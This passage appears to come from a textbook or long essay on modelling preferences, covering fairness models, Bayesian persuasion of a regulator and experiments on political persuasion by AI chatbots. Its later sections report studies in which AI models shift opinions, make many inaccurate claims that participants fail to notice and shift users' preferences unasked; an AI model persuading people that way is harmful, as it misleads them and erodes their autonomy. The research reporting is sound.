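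The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replies that people can treat their future utilities as one more thing they are uncertain about. Suppose 70 per cent of people similar to the chooser came to value parenthood at 10, and 30 per cent at −5. The expected utility of parenthood to her is then 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5, which she can compare with the value of remaining childless. Paul objects that someone who decides from statistics like these is no longer choosing by her own sense of what her life would be like.

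Paul's objection matters less to a modeller who only wants to predict the choice. But the calculation also assumes that the person's utilities before and after the change share a scale, the same assumption needed to compare two people's utilities.

### Telling the causes apart

A researcher who has only the official's responses from March and September cannot tell which of these causes changed the answers. Testing for each cause requires different data.

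| Possible cause | What to ask | Expected pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The same question in the same words, many times | Reversals in both directions, mostly in close calls, and no more common after longer gaps |
| Wording | Equivalent descriptions, assigned at random | Answers that move with the description |
| Present bias | The same decision, in advance and when it falls due | More reluctance when the cost is immediate |
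| Lasting change | The same questions over months, in several wordings | A shift that persists |

New information can also produce the last two patterns, so the researcher should ask the official how likely she thinks each outcome is. If her estimates have not changed, a lasting shift in her preferences more likely reflects a change in her tastes.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes similar tests for people whose judgements train AI systems. It treats answers that vary with wording as a sign of constructed preferences, and answers that vary over time as a sign that the person has no real attitude. The second inference does not always hold, because the kidney studies show that people with consistent priorities also waver when the choice is close.

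Random errors can also look like a change in preferences. Suppose an official faces ten choices between a safe option and a risky one, and she prefers the safe option in three of them. If she is so tired that she picks at random, she will choose the safe option about five times and seem to have become more cautious. The meta-analysis *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* concludes that errors of this kind explain the apparent link between cognitive ability and attitudes to risk.

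### Evidence of stability

Some measured preferences are fairly stable. Researchers usually check stability with a test–retest correlation, which compares people's scores on two dates and equals 1 if everyone keeps exactly the same position relative to the others. It can miss a change that everyone shares, and would still be 1 if every official became more cautious by the same amount.

*Meta-Analyses of the Temporal Stability and Convergent Validity of Risk Preference Measures* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data from panel surveys, which question the same people repeatedly over the years. People's reports of how willing they are to take risks, and how often they take them, were more stable than their behaviour in tasks designed to measure risk-taking. A noisy task gives a low correlation between repeated measurements even if nobody's preferences change, so the study used a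 model that separates measurement error from systematic differences between people. Stability also varied with age and with the kind of risk, such as smoking or investment.

*Measuring time and risk preferences* reports that individuals' impatience and attitudes to risk, as estimated from two choice tasks, were "remarkably stable over time". The estimates matched people's reports of their own financial decisions but were largely unrelated to their decisions in other areas.

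Measures of risk attitude that are stable over time may still disagree with each other. Pedroni and colleagues (2017) found that people's apparent attitudes to risk depended on how those attitudes were measured, partly because people used different strategies in different tasks. Bagaïni and colleagues also found low agreement between measures. An official's answers to a questionnaire about financial risk may therefore predict her answers to the same questionnaire years later, yet reveal little about how she will vote on releasing an AI model.

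## Fairness and why it is hard to write into a utility function

An official whose ranking of options never changes can still be hard to model if she cares how other people fare or how a result came about. Economists have studied such concerns mainly through the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, offers a second player, the responder, a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they split the money that way, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, so a proposer who knew this would offer almost nothing.

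*Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40 per cent of the money on average. Responders rejected 16 per cent of offers, and were more likely to reject small shares. The share offered and the rejection rate both fell somewhat as the sum grew. But when Indonesian players divided a sum worth three months' income, more than half of the offers were still between 40 and 50 per cent.

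Some of this generosity is caution about rejection. In the dictator game, where the second player cannot refuse, *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024) puts the average gift at about 20 per cent, half the usual offer in the ultimatum game.

### Envy and guilt

The best-known formula for these concerns comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. It represents inequity aversion, the willingness to give up some of one's own payoff to avoid an unequal result. If a player gets x and the other player gets y, her utility is

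U = x − a × max(y − x, 0) − b × max(x − y, 0).

The envy parameter a measures how much a person minds having less than others, and the guilt parameter b measures how much she minds having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that b is at least 0, less than 1 and no greater than a.

Suppose the proposer offers the responder y out of 10, and y is less than 5. Accepting would leave her 10 − 2y behind, so it is worth y − a(10 − 2y) to her. Rejecting is worth 0, because both players get nothing and there is no gap between them. She therefore rejects any offer below

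10a / (1 + 2a).

If a is 1, she rejects offers below 3.33, and if a is 4, she rejects offers below 4.44. The threshold stays below 5 however large a is, so she always accepts an equal split.

Each unit the proposer gives away costs her 1 and narrows the gap by 2, which reduces her guilt by 2b. She offers half if b is above 0.5, and only as much as she thinks she needs to if b is lower.

A selfish proposer can still do best by offering a third of the money. Fehr and Schmidt suggested a population in which a, the weight people put on getting less than the other player, is 0 for 30 per cent of people, 0.5 for 30 per cent, 1 for 30 per cent and 4 for the remaining 10 per cent. If a selfish proposer offers 3.33 out of 10, 90 per cent of responders accept and she averages 0.9 × 6.67 = 6. If she offers 2.5, only 60 per cent accept and she averages 4.5. If she offers 4.44, everyone accepts but she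 keeps only 5.56. A modeller who sees someone offer a third of the money therefore cannot tell whether she cares about fairness or expects the responder to.

The formula also explains why people who dislike inequality can look selfish in a market. In an experiment in four countries, nine proposers competed to make the best offer to one responder. Within about six rounds, the responder was getting nearly all the money. A proposer who disliked this result could not prevent it by offering less, because a rival's offer would win instead.

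### Two states dividing the gains from an AI agreement

Suppose two states could together gain $10 billion by recognising each other's safety tests for AI systems, but will gain nothing if either refuses. State A has 80 per cent of their combined computing power and State B has 20 per cent. State A proposes how to divide the gains. If the officials who decide for State B have an envy parameter of 1 and consider an equal split fair, they will reject anything below $3.33 billion.

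Fehr and Schmidt treated equality as the fair result because participants enter a laboratory as equals and get their roles at random. States do not meet on those terms. State B's officials might think that each side's share should match its computing power, which would make their fair share $2 billion. Fehr and Charness give a version of the formula for such cases, in which a player compares what she gets with her own fair share, a fraction s of the total X. Someone who falls 1 short of an equal share is 2 behind the other player, so a penalty of 2a for each unit of shortfall reproduces the earlier result when s is one half. The officials then reject any offer below

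2asX / (1 + 2a).

With a at 1 and s at 0.2, the threshold is $1.33 billion. The officials mind unfair treatment as much as before, but they would now accept $1.5 billion, which they would have refused when they thought equality was fair.

Each state may prefer the standard that favours it. If State A wants shares in proportion to computing power, State B wants equal shares, and both have an envy parameter of 1, State A will reject anything below $5.33 billion and State B anything below $3.33 billion. These minimums total $8.67 billion, so a deal is possible. If both parameters were 2, the minimums would be $6.4 billion and $4 billion, which total more than the $10 billion available. The states would then lose the whole $10 billion because they disagreed about what was fair. If they shared either standard, their minimums would total less than $10 billion at any level of envy.

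People hold different standards of fairness. Fehr and Charness describe an experiment by Alexander Cappelen and colleagues in which participants chose how much to invest, and each investment was doubled or quadrupled at random. Participants were then put in pairs and chose how to divide each pair's combined proceeds. The researchers estimated that 43.5 per cent favoured equal shares whatever each person had invested, 38.1 per cent favoured shares in proportion to investment, ignoring luck, and 18.4 per cent thought people should keep whatever their investment had produced, luck included.

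A state's computing power could be seen as the result of investment or of luck. The state may have paid for its data centres, but it may also have cheap energy or an ally that makes the best chips. So governments that agree to reward contributions could still disagree about which ones count.

### Intentions, excuses and the other options

The Fehr–Schmidt formula depends only on the final payoffs. The economist Matthew Rabin argued in 1993 that people also respond to intentions, and want to reward kindness and punish hostility. Fehr and Schmidt agreed that intentions matter but left them out to keep the model simple. To include them, a modeller has to make each player's utility depend on what that player believes the other was trying to do.

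In a 2003 experiment by Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, proposers could keep 8 and offer the responder 2, or choose one alternative that the experimenters had fixed. When the alternative was an equal split, 44 per cent of responders rejected the offer of 2. When the proposer had no real alternative, only 18 per cent did. The formula predicts the same rejection rate in both cases because the payoffs are the same.

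People also use excuses. In a 2007 study by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang, dictators chose between $6 for themselves with $1 for another person, and $5 for each. About three-quarters chose the equal split, which by the formula requires a guilt parameter above 0.2. Other dictators saw only their own payoffs, but could click a button at no cost to learn whether the $6 option was better or worse for the other person. Someone with a guilt parameter above 0.2 should click, since the answer could change her choice, but 44 per cent of these dictators did not. Among those whose hidden payoffs matched the first group's, fewer than 40 per cent chose the equal split. Many people who act fairly when they know the consequences apparently prefer not to know them. An executive who cares about job losses might avoid commissioning a study of how many jobs a new system will eliminate for the same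 reason.

The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that choices can depend on what other options are available. A dinner guest might decline the last apple, for example, but take one if there were more. In 2007, the economist John List found a similar effect with money. When dictators could only give, about seven in ten gave something. When they could also take $1 from the other person, about a third gave, and when they could take up to $5, about one in ten did. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, someone who pays to narrow a gap would never prefer to widen it, so the chance to take should not stop her from giving. Perhaps keeping everything looks mean when the only alternative is to give, but restrained when taking is also possible.

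### Diamond's coin toss

Officials often divide things among other people. The formula doesn't cover these cases, because it compares a person's own payoff with everyone else's. Suppose an official has one grant of computing time to give and two equally deserving research groups, A and B. She is indifferent about which group gets it, but she may still prefer tossing a coin to giving it to either group outright, because the toss gives both a fair chance. The economist Peter Diamond raised a case like this in 1967 as an objection to applying expected utility theory to social decisions.

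Her preference for the coin toss violates the independence axiom. Because she considers A at least as good as B, the axiom requires her to consider ½A + ½A at least as good as ½B + ½A. The first is the same as giving the grant to A, and the second is the coin toss, which she prefers. Her preference also conflicts with expected utility. If giving the grant to either group is worth 10 to her, the toss is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10, the same as giving it to A. She satisfies the other axioms here, since she can compare all three options and her ranking is not circular.

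Many people will turn down a larger donation to keep a procedure fair. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which a charity would give $10 to whichever of two poor Kenyan families held the winning ticket out of 20. A computer had already divided ten of the tickets, and a student in California divided the rest. Most students tried to even out the families' overall chances. The researchers then offered to raise the prize to as much as $15 if the student gave all her tickets to the family she had favoured less. Students refused the extra $5 in 47 per cent of cases. One family would win either way, so a student who cared only about the result would have had no reason to refuse.

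### Fair in advance, then fair again

Andreoni and colleagues also let students change their minds midway through the lottery. Suppose the computer has given all ten of its tickets to family A. A student who wants equal chances gives all ten of hers to family B. She then learns that the winning ticket is one of hers, but not which one. Family B is now certain to win if she does nothing, but she can make the chances equal again by moving five of her tickets to family A.

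In 44 per cent of cases, students first equalised the overall chances and then, on learning that the winner was among their own tickets, divided those equally. In only 17 per cent did they equalise the overall chances and then leave the tickets unchanged. The first pattern looks fair at each step, but a student who follows it whenever she can gives family A a 75 per cent chance overall, because family A wins for certain if the computer's tickets win, which happens half the time, and has an even chance otherwise.

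The economist Mark Machina imagined a mother who would not make this revision. She has one treat and two children, Abby and Ben, and would rather toss a coin for it than simply give it to either child. Abby wins the toss. Ben argues that his mother should toss again, because she still prefers a toss to giving Abby the treat. She refuses, because Ben has had his chance. She takes past risks into account, whereas most of the students ignored them.

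If the students were like the manager who plans a safety test and then keeps postponing it, they should have welcomed a way to bind themselves. Andreoni and colleagues offered 72 students a way to do so, and the students strictly preferred to commit themselves 41 per cent of the time and to stay free 30 per cent of the time. But those who tended to switch to an equal division wanted to stay free more often than the others. When asked to plan ahead, many students made the chances equal and also gave instructions to divide their own tickets equally if one of those tickets won. They seem to have followed a simple rule, to make the chances equal now, and to have seen no conflict. Several said they had used the same reasoning both times.

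The official who awards computing time by lottery may therefore face demands to redistribute it once people know who has lost, including from people who sincerely supported the lottery. Andreoni and colleagues expect the same problem in areas like health insurance and access to education.

### Putting fairness into the outcome

Broome's answer to the puzzle of the last apple also works for the coin toss. "A gets the grant after a fair toss" and "A gets the grant because the official picked A" can count as different outcomes. If the first is worth 11 to the official and the second 10, with the same numbers for B, the toss is worth 11 and she should prefer it. Her preference no longer violates the independence axiom, because the toss is not a mixture of the two outcomes she could have chosen outright. The mother is consistent too, since giving Ben the treat after Abby has won is a different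 outcome from giving it to him after one fair toss.

This creates a technical problem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires the official to rank every lottery over her outcomes, including lotteries that cannot happen. For example, a lottery cannot give "A gets the grant after a fair toss" a probability of 90 per cent if the only other prize is that B gets it after the same toss, because a fair toss gives each of them a 50 per cent chance.

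The more common objection is that freely redescribing outcomes can make any behaviour consistent, including choices based on circular preferences. The manager who prefers release plan B to A, C to B and A to C seems to have such preferences. But if "B when A was the alternative" and "B when C was the alternative" are separate outcomes, the manager never ranks the same outcome twice, so there is no circle.

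Broome accepts that redescription needs a limit. He proposes to treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. A fair chance plausibly gives the official a reason for such a preference, but the mere presence of plan A on the menu does not give the manager one. The test is reasonable for judging people but less useful for predicting them, because an official may care about differences that the test rules out.

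A modeller can avoid the objection by fixing the list of outcomes before seeing the choices she wants to explain. If a fair toss adds 1 to the value of the grant, the official should give the grant to A outright once doing so brings an extra benefit worth more than 1. That prediction can fail, and Andreoni and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they offered their students larger prizes.

### Whether fairness parameters carry over

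A fairness parameter is useful for prediction only if a value from one situation also works in another. Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used Fehr and Schmidt's work as a case study in how the field should raise its standards. They complained, among other things, that Fehr and Schmidt had changed the parameters to suit new data. The 1999 paper used the four levels of envy given earlier, but three later papers on contracts assumed that 60 per cent of people were selfish and the other 40 per cent had an envy parameter of 2 and a guilt parameter of 0.6.

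Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, replied that they used the second set as a simplification because the contract games were very tedious to solve with four types of player. They had used the same simplified set in all three papers and called their original comparison across games "rather crude". Eckel and Gintis (2009), in *Blaming the Messenger*, also defended the research on social preferences. In their rejoinder, Binmore and Shaked said that neither reply had disputed the facts in their critique.

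The critics are right that the original and simplified parameters are not interchangeable, because they give different predictions in the ultimatum game. With the original parameters, a selfish proposer does best by offering a third of the money and averages only 3 out of 10 if she offers nothing. With the simplified parameters, she averages 6 whether she offers nothing, which 60 per cent of responders accept, or 4, which everyone accepts.

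Fehr and Schmidt's better defence is that the model made some accurate predictions. In one contract game, it predicted an average wage of 15.0 and an average effort of 5.4, and the observed averages were 15.0 and 5.2. It did worse on bonuses, predicting 6.2 when employers paid 10.4. Fehr and Schmidt concede that it predicts individuals less well than averages, and that many employers behaved inconsistently from round to round. They also object that Binmore and Shaked's preferred explanation, in which the setting triggers a social norm, can fit any result unless someone specifies the norms in advance. Critics raise the same objection to free redescription.

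Later evidence supports the model's general direction more than any particular number. Nunnari and Pozzi's *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (2022) analysed 289 estimates from 40 articles and found averages of 0.47 for envy and 0.33 for guilt. About 40 per cent of the envy estimates were zero or negative. Estimates also depended on the task. Fehr and Charness report that another version of the analysis put average envy at 0.27 in dictator experiments and 0.73 in games where players respond to each other. A responder with the first value would reject offers below 1.74 out of 10, and one with the second would reject offers below 2.96. A result in Stringhi's *Guilt and Fairness* (2026) fits the theory's direction well. When one player in a trust game started with twice as much money, the proportion of partners who chose to share with that player fell from 44 to 20 per cent.

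Other motives can reverse the prediction. In an experiment reported in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (Charness and Rabin, 2002), half the participants chose 375 for themselves and 750 for someone else over 400 each. They gave up 25 and ended up with less than the other person, which no one with a positive envy parameter would do. Charness and Rabin concluded that people care more about raising everyone's payoffs, especially those of the worst off, than about reducing differences.

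Their participants were students, who may be more selfish than the wider public. In the studies that Fehr and Charness compare, a standard test classed 7 to 12 per cent of students as averse to inequality and 29 to 58 per cent as selfish. In broader samples, it classed 23 to 68 per cent of people as averse to inequality and 5 to 20 per cent as selfish. A modeller who took State B's envy parameter from student experiments could therefore underestimate how readily its voters would reject an unequal AI agreement. The modeller would also still have no measurement of the ministers who negotiate it.

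## How persuasion changes beliefs, weights and choices

In the example of two states dividing the gains from an AI agreement, State B's officials would settle for $2 billion less if they thought it fair to divide the gains in proportion to computing power rather than equally. State A could therefore gain by persuading them to change their standard of fairness, without telling them anything new about AI.

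### Three routes to a different decision

Suppose the regulator choosing between Rule X and Rule Y values each rule by working out

m × w × v

for safety and for access, and adding the two results. Here v is how well she believes the rule does on that consideration, w is the weight she gives it, and m, between 0 and 1, is how far it is on her mind when she decides. She has settled on a weight of 0.45 for safety and 0.55 for access, and has both fully in mind. Rule X, which scores 8 for safety and 3 for access, is worth 5.25 to her. Rule Y, which scores 3 and 8, is worth 5.75, so she plans to sign Y.

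An opponent of Rule Y could give her new information, which changes v. If accident reports lower her estimate of Y's safety from 3 to 1, Y's worth falls to 4.85 and she signs X. He could instead argue that safety deserves more weight because people can recover from a late product but not from a fatal accident. If that raises w for safety to 0.55, X is worth 5.75 and Y 5.25, although she expects the same results from each rule as before. Or he could give her a briefing that describes accidents at length and mentions access in one line. If this halves m for access, X is worth 4.43 and Y 3.55.

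We could not tell from her signature alone which of these had happened, as with the official's two votes on releasing a model. However, a reminder about access from a colleague would undo the effect of the briefing but not the effect of the argument.

In a model with a fixed utility function, only new information can persuade her, because the model holds her weights constant and assumes that she already has every relevant consideration in mind. A defender of the model could reply, in the spirit of Stigler and Becker, that she has always wanted to promote public welfare and learned from the argument how much safety contributes to it. This is sometimes true, but when it is, further evidence about welfare should be able to change her mind back. It is hard to say what evidence would do this for State B's officials and their standard of fairness.

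### Persuading a perfect reasoner

A developer can influence even a regulator who has fixed utilities and reasons perfectly. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed how in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), with the example of a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a case before a judge rules on it. In an AI version, the regulator thinks a system is 30 per cent likely to be safe and will approve it if that probability reaches 50 per cent. She never approves without a test, and approves 30 per cent of the time if the test always shows whether the system is safe.

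The developer designs a test that every safe system passes, along with three in seven unsafe ones. Of every 100 systems, 30 are safe and 70 are unsafe, so 30 of each pass. Because half of the systems that pass are safe, a pass raises the regulator's estimate that a system is safe to exactly 50 per cent, and she approves it. She now approves 60 per cent of systems, although she knows how the test works, sees the true result and draws the correct conclusion from it.

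No test could win the developer approval more often. A rational person's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates that new evidence might lead her to, weighted by their probabilities. With this test, she has a 60 per cent chance of ending at 50 per cent and a 40 per cent chance of ending at zero, which averages 30 per cent. Since she approves only if her estimate is at least 50 per cent, she can approve at most 30 ÷ 50, or 60 per cent, of the time.

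The regulator gains nothing from this test. If approving a safe system is worth 1 to her and approving an unsafe one is worth −1, her 30 good approvals and 30 bad ones cancel out. She could do better by binding herself to approve a system only if she is at least 75 per cent sure it is safe. The developer's best test would then pass one in seven of the unsafe systems, and she would approve 40 systems, 30 of them safe. Without a binding rule, the developer could offer a test that left her 60 per cent sure, and she would then rather approve than refuse.

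The example assumes that the developer chooses the test in advance and reports whatever it shows. If he could repeat it in private until the system passed, the regulator should trust a pass less. For the same reason, a perfect reasoner who knew that someone would argue for a ban whatever the facts were should allow for that, so her estimates should not move towards the ban on average. In experiments where a researcher assigns the persuader a side, real audiences do move towards that side on average. That need not be a mistake in reasoning, since they may have underestimated how strong the case for that side was.

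### Political conversations with AI

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for a particular side, and rated it again. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, the AI moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who disagreed at first.

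Conversation with an AI model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message the same model wrote. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. A month after talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o, participants retained 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with campaign advertisements. Their two experiments had 19,145 participants and tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower college fees, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points and a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. On a higher minimum wage, the chatbots raised opposition by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement the researchers tested in an earlier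 study. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. The videos lasted a minute at most, while the conversations typically lasted seven turns, so the chatbots' advantage may come partly from holding people's attention for longer.

A third project, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), gave human persuaders a better chance. It analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included members of the public, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some returned after eight hours of coaching, during which they could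 practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

| Persuader | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

When the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero.

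### What the facts did

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it can make. In the comparison with experts, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to the debaters' typing speed and message length, it made about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. *Just the Facts* (2026) offers similar evidence from an experiment in which an AI talked to people about conspiracy theories they believed. Conversations in which the AI gave facts and counterarguments without trying to persuade lowered belief by 11.6 points, about as much as the standard persuasive conversations did. An AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument was much less effective.

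Chen and colleagues found that instructing models to use facts made Claude and Grok more persuasive but reduced the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17.1 to 12.7 points.

The AI's claims did not have to be true to persuade people. In the 2025 experiments, fact-checking rated 81 per cent of them as accurate, but the most persuasive versions of the AI tended to be less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Telling a model to invent evidence made it no more persuasive, so falsehood itself did not seem to help. The errors look more like a by-product of making many claims quickly.

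Participants were poor at noticing these errors. In the comparison with experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether people felt their partner had lied (r = 0.05). Participants seem to have treated claims as evidence without being able to judge its quality. The regulator in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example knows exactly how often an unsafe system passes the test, but these participants had no comparable knowledge about the AI.

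These results suggest that information caused most of the change, but they do not rule out a change in weights. Someone who becomes more favourable to a minimum wage may have revised her forecast of job losses or come to care more about low-paid workers, and a rating of agreement cannot show which. A study described in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) comes closer to separating beliefs from weights. Talking to a chatbot weakened people's beliefs that eating meat is necessary or natural, but not their beliefs that it is nice or normal. This fits the idea that arguments change beliefs more easily than tastes, though whether eating meat is normal is partly a factual question.

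### From opinion to action

Changing what people think is different from getting them to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 UK adults to support one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as signing only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Conversations about the petition raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with conversations on a neutral topic.

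The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither differed significantly from zero, though a moderate correlation could have been missed with so few versions to compare. Even so, giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst of the eight for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a combination of all the strategies.

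Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. Many signers may therefore have kept the same ranking and only been prompted to act on it. Similarly, a lobbyist could get a legislator to sponsor a testing bill she already favours without changing her beliefs or her weights, and a modeller would then be wrong to infer from the sponsorship that her preferences had changed.

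AI can also persuade people to donate money. In the comparison with experts, people who talked to an AI about Save the Children gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group, and those who talked to professional canvassers gave 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable in a new donation decision.

### Attempts to change minds about AI risk

Views about AI risk itself have been much harder to move among people who have studied the subject. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included 169 specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments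 over four months of discussion, but neither group materially changed the other's views.

Some of the same researchers then organised an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. For eight weeks in 2023, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics read, made forecasts and debated. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent, but three of the six members who lowered their estimates attributed the change to growing public and official attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the disagreement. The participants also did not expect events to settle it soon. Learning the answer to one of the most informative questions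 they found, which will be known by 2030, would on average close only about 5 per cent of the gap.

Lasting disagreement of this kind need not mean that anyone reasons badly. Aumann proved in 1976 that two perfect reasoners cannot disagree if they start from the same probabilities and their current estimates are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. But these groups started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group reasoned that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones extinct. Karger and colleagues, however, think the tournament's results fit people who were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed.

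The dispute seems to be mainly about beliefs. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of debates on Lex Fridman's podcast, attributes disagreement about existential risk to different assumptions about cause and effect, not different moral values. New evidence should therefore help in principle, but so far it has not shown whom to trust. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening so early, and specialists 8.6 per cent. Yet across the 38 questions with known answers, people's accuracy was unrelated to their views on long-term risk.

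People who are new to a subject change their beliefs about it more easily. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares surveyed people at a Harvard event where Soares argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction and Kestin put counterarguments to him. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. It rose by 12 points among those who had heard only a little about the subject. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. The audience had chosen to attend, there was no control group, and one of the two researchers was the speaker, so the average rise is weak evidence of what such a talk would do elsewhere. The contrast between newcomers and experts is more informative, though the groups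 were small.

*DeliberationBench* (2026) reports that 43.8 per cent of participants who discussed generative AI policy with a chatbot said the conversation had changed their views.

Drawing people's attention to one danger does not necessarily make them neglect another. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed news headlines to 10,800 people in three experiments. Headlines about catastrophe did not distract them from present harms, which worried them more than catastrophe throughout. But concern about AI does not guarantee action. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who include communications professionals with a practical interest in finding messages that work, argue that messages about extinction have failed to produce sustained public mobilisation.

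### Whether persuasion is strong or weak

Evidence from elections suggests that persuasion is usually weak. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck later reported 59 experiments in which political advertisements had small effects regardless of the message, sender or audience.

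The experiments with AI show that people's views can shift by 10 points or more in 15 minutes. Both findings can hold, because voters in an election already know a lot about the candidates, hear from both sides and ignore most of what campaigns send them. Participants in the AI experiments discussed a single policy, heard one side and were paid for their time.

Reach and timing matter as much as the size of the effect. Suppose one voter in 20 has a conversation that moves her by 12.9 points, of which 1.9 remain some months later, as in the comparison with experts. Average opinion would shift by about 0.6 points on the day and 0.1 points later. Both shifts are negligible for most purposes, but the first could matter in a close referendum the next morning. On a five-member commission, persuading one undecided member on the day of the vote could decide the result.

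### Professionals with stakes and advisers

The people in these experiments had little reason to resist. They risked nothing by changing their minds, had no advisers to consult and would probably never deal with the persuader again. An official who has defended a position in public would have something to lose by abandoning it, and her staff can check a lobbyist's claims. Checking could make a large difference, since people in the experiments mostly didn't notice false claims.

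Knowledge of an issue appears to give some protection against persuasion. The AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, against 7.0 among those who knew less), and the experts in the studies of AI risk barely changed their views. But those experts had considered the question for years. An official facing her first bill on AI audits may have no settled view, so she may respond more like a survey participant.

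Officials also know that lobbyists want something from them, but the evidence on whether knowing this helps them resist persuasion is mixed. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans messages about policies few people had firm opinions on. The messages moved support by 9.7 points on average, and telling readers that an AI had written them made no significant difference. In *Just the Facts*, telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect either.

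Warnings that give people a reason for distrust seem to work better. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), people who had read that a chatbot was politically biased rated it as less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short general warning before the conversation also gave some protection. An official who knows which company is paying a lobbyist has a similar reason to distrust the lobbyist.

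Professionals may also be more exposed to influence than survey participants in one respect, because many of them consult AI systems every day, and these systems can shift users' preferences even when nobody has asked them to persuade. Direct tests on people in positions of responsibility are rare, though they include a field experiment on state legislators and an experiment on managers. Until there are more, a modeller could use the survey results to predict roughly how a legislator's constituents will react to an unfamiliar AI bill on the day they hear the case for it. The results are a poor basis for predicting how she will vote after her staff have checked the claims and the bill's opponents have replied.

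## Strategic models whose players have incomplete preferences

An argument can change how much weight one official gives to safety, but whether that slows an AI race also depends on what rival companies and governments do. Models of such races usually give each side a single utility function. A modeller can instead include players who have not settled how to weigh safety against winning, though the model may then allow several outcomes rather than predict one.

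### The standard race model

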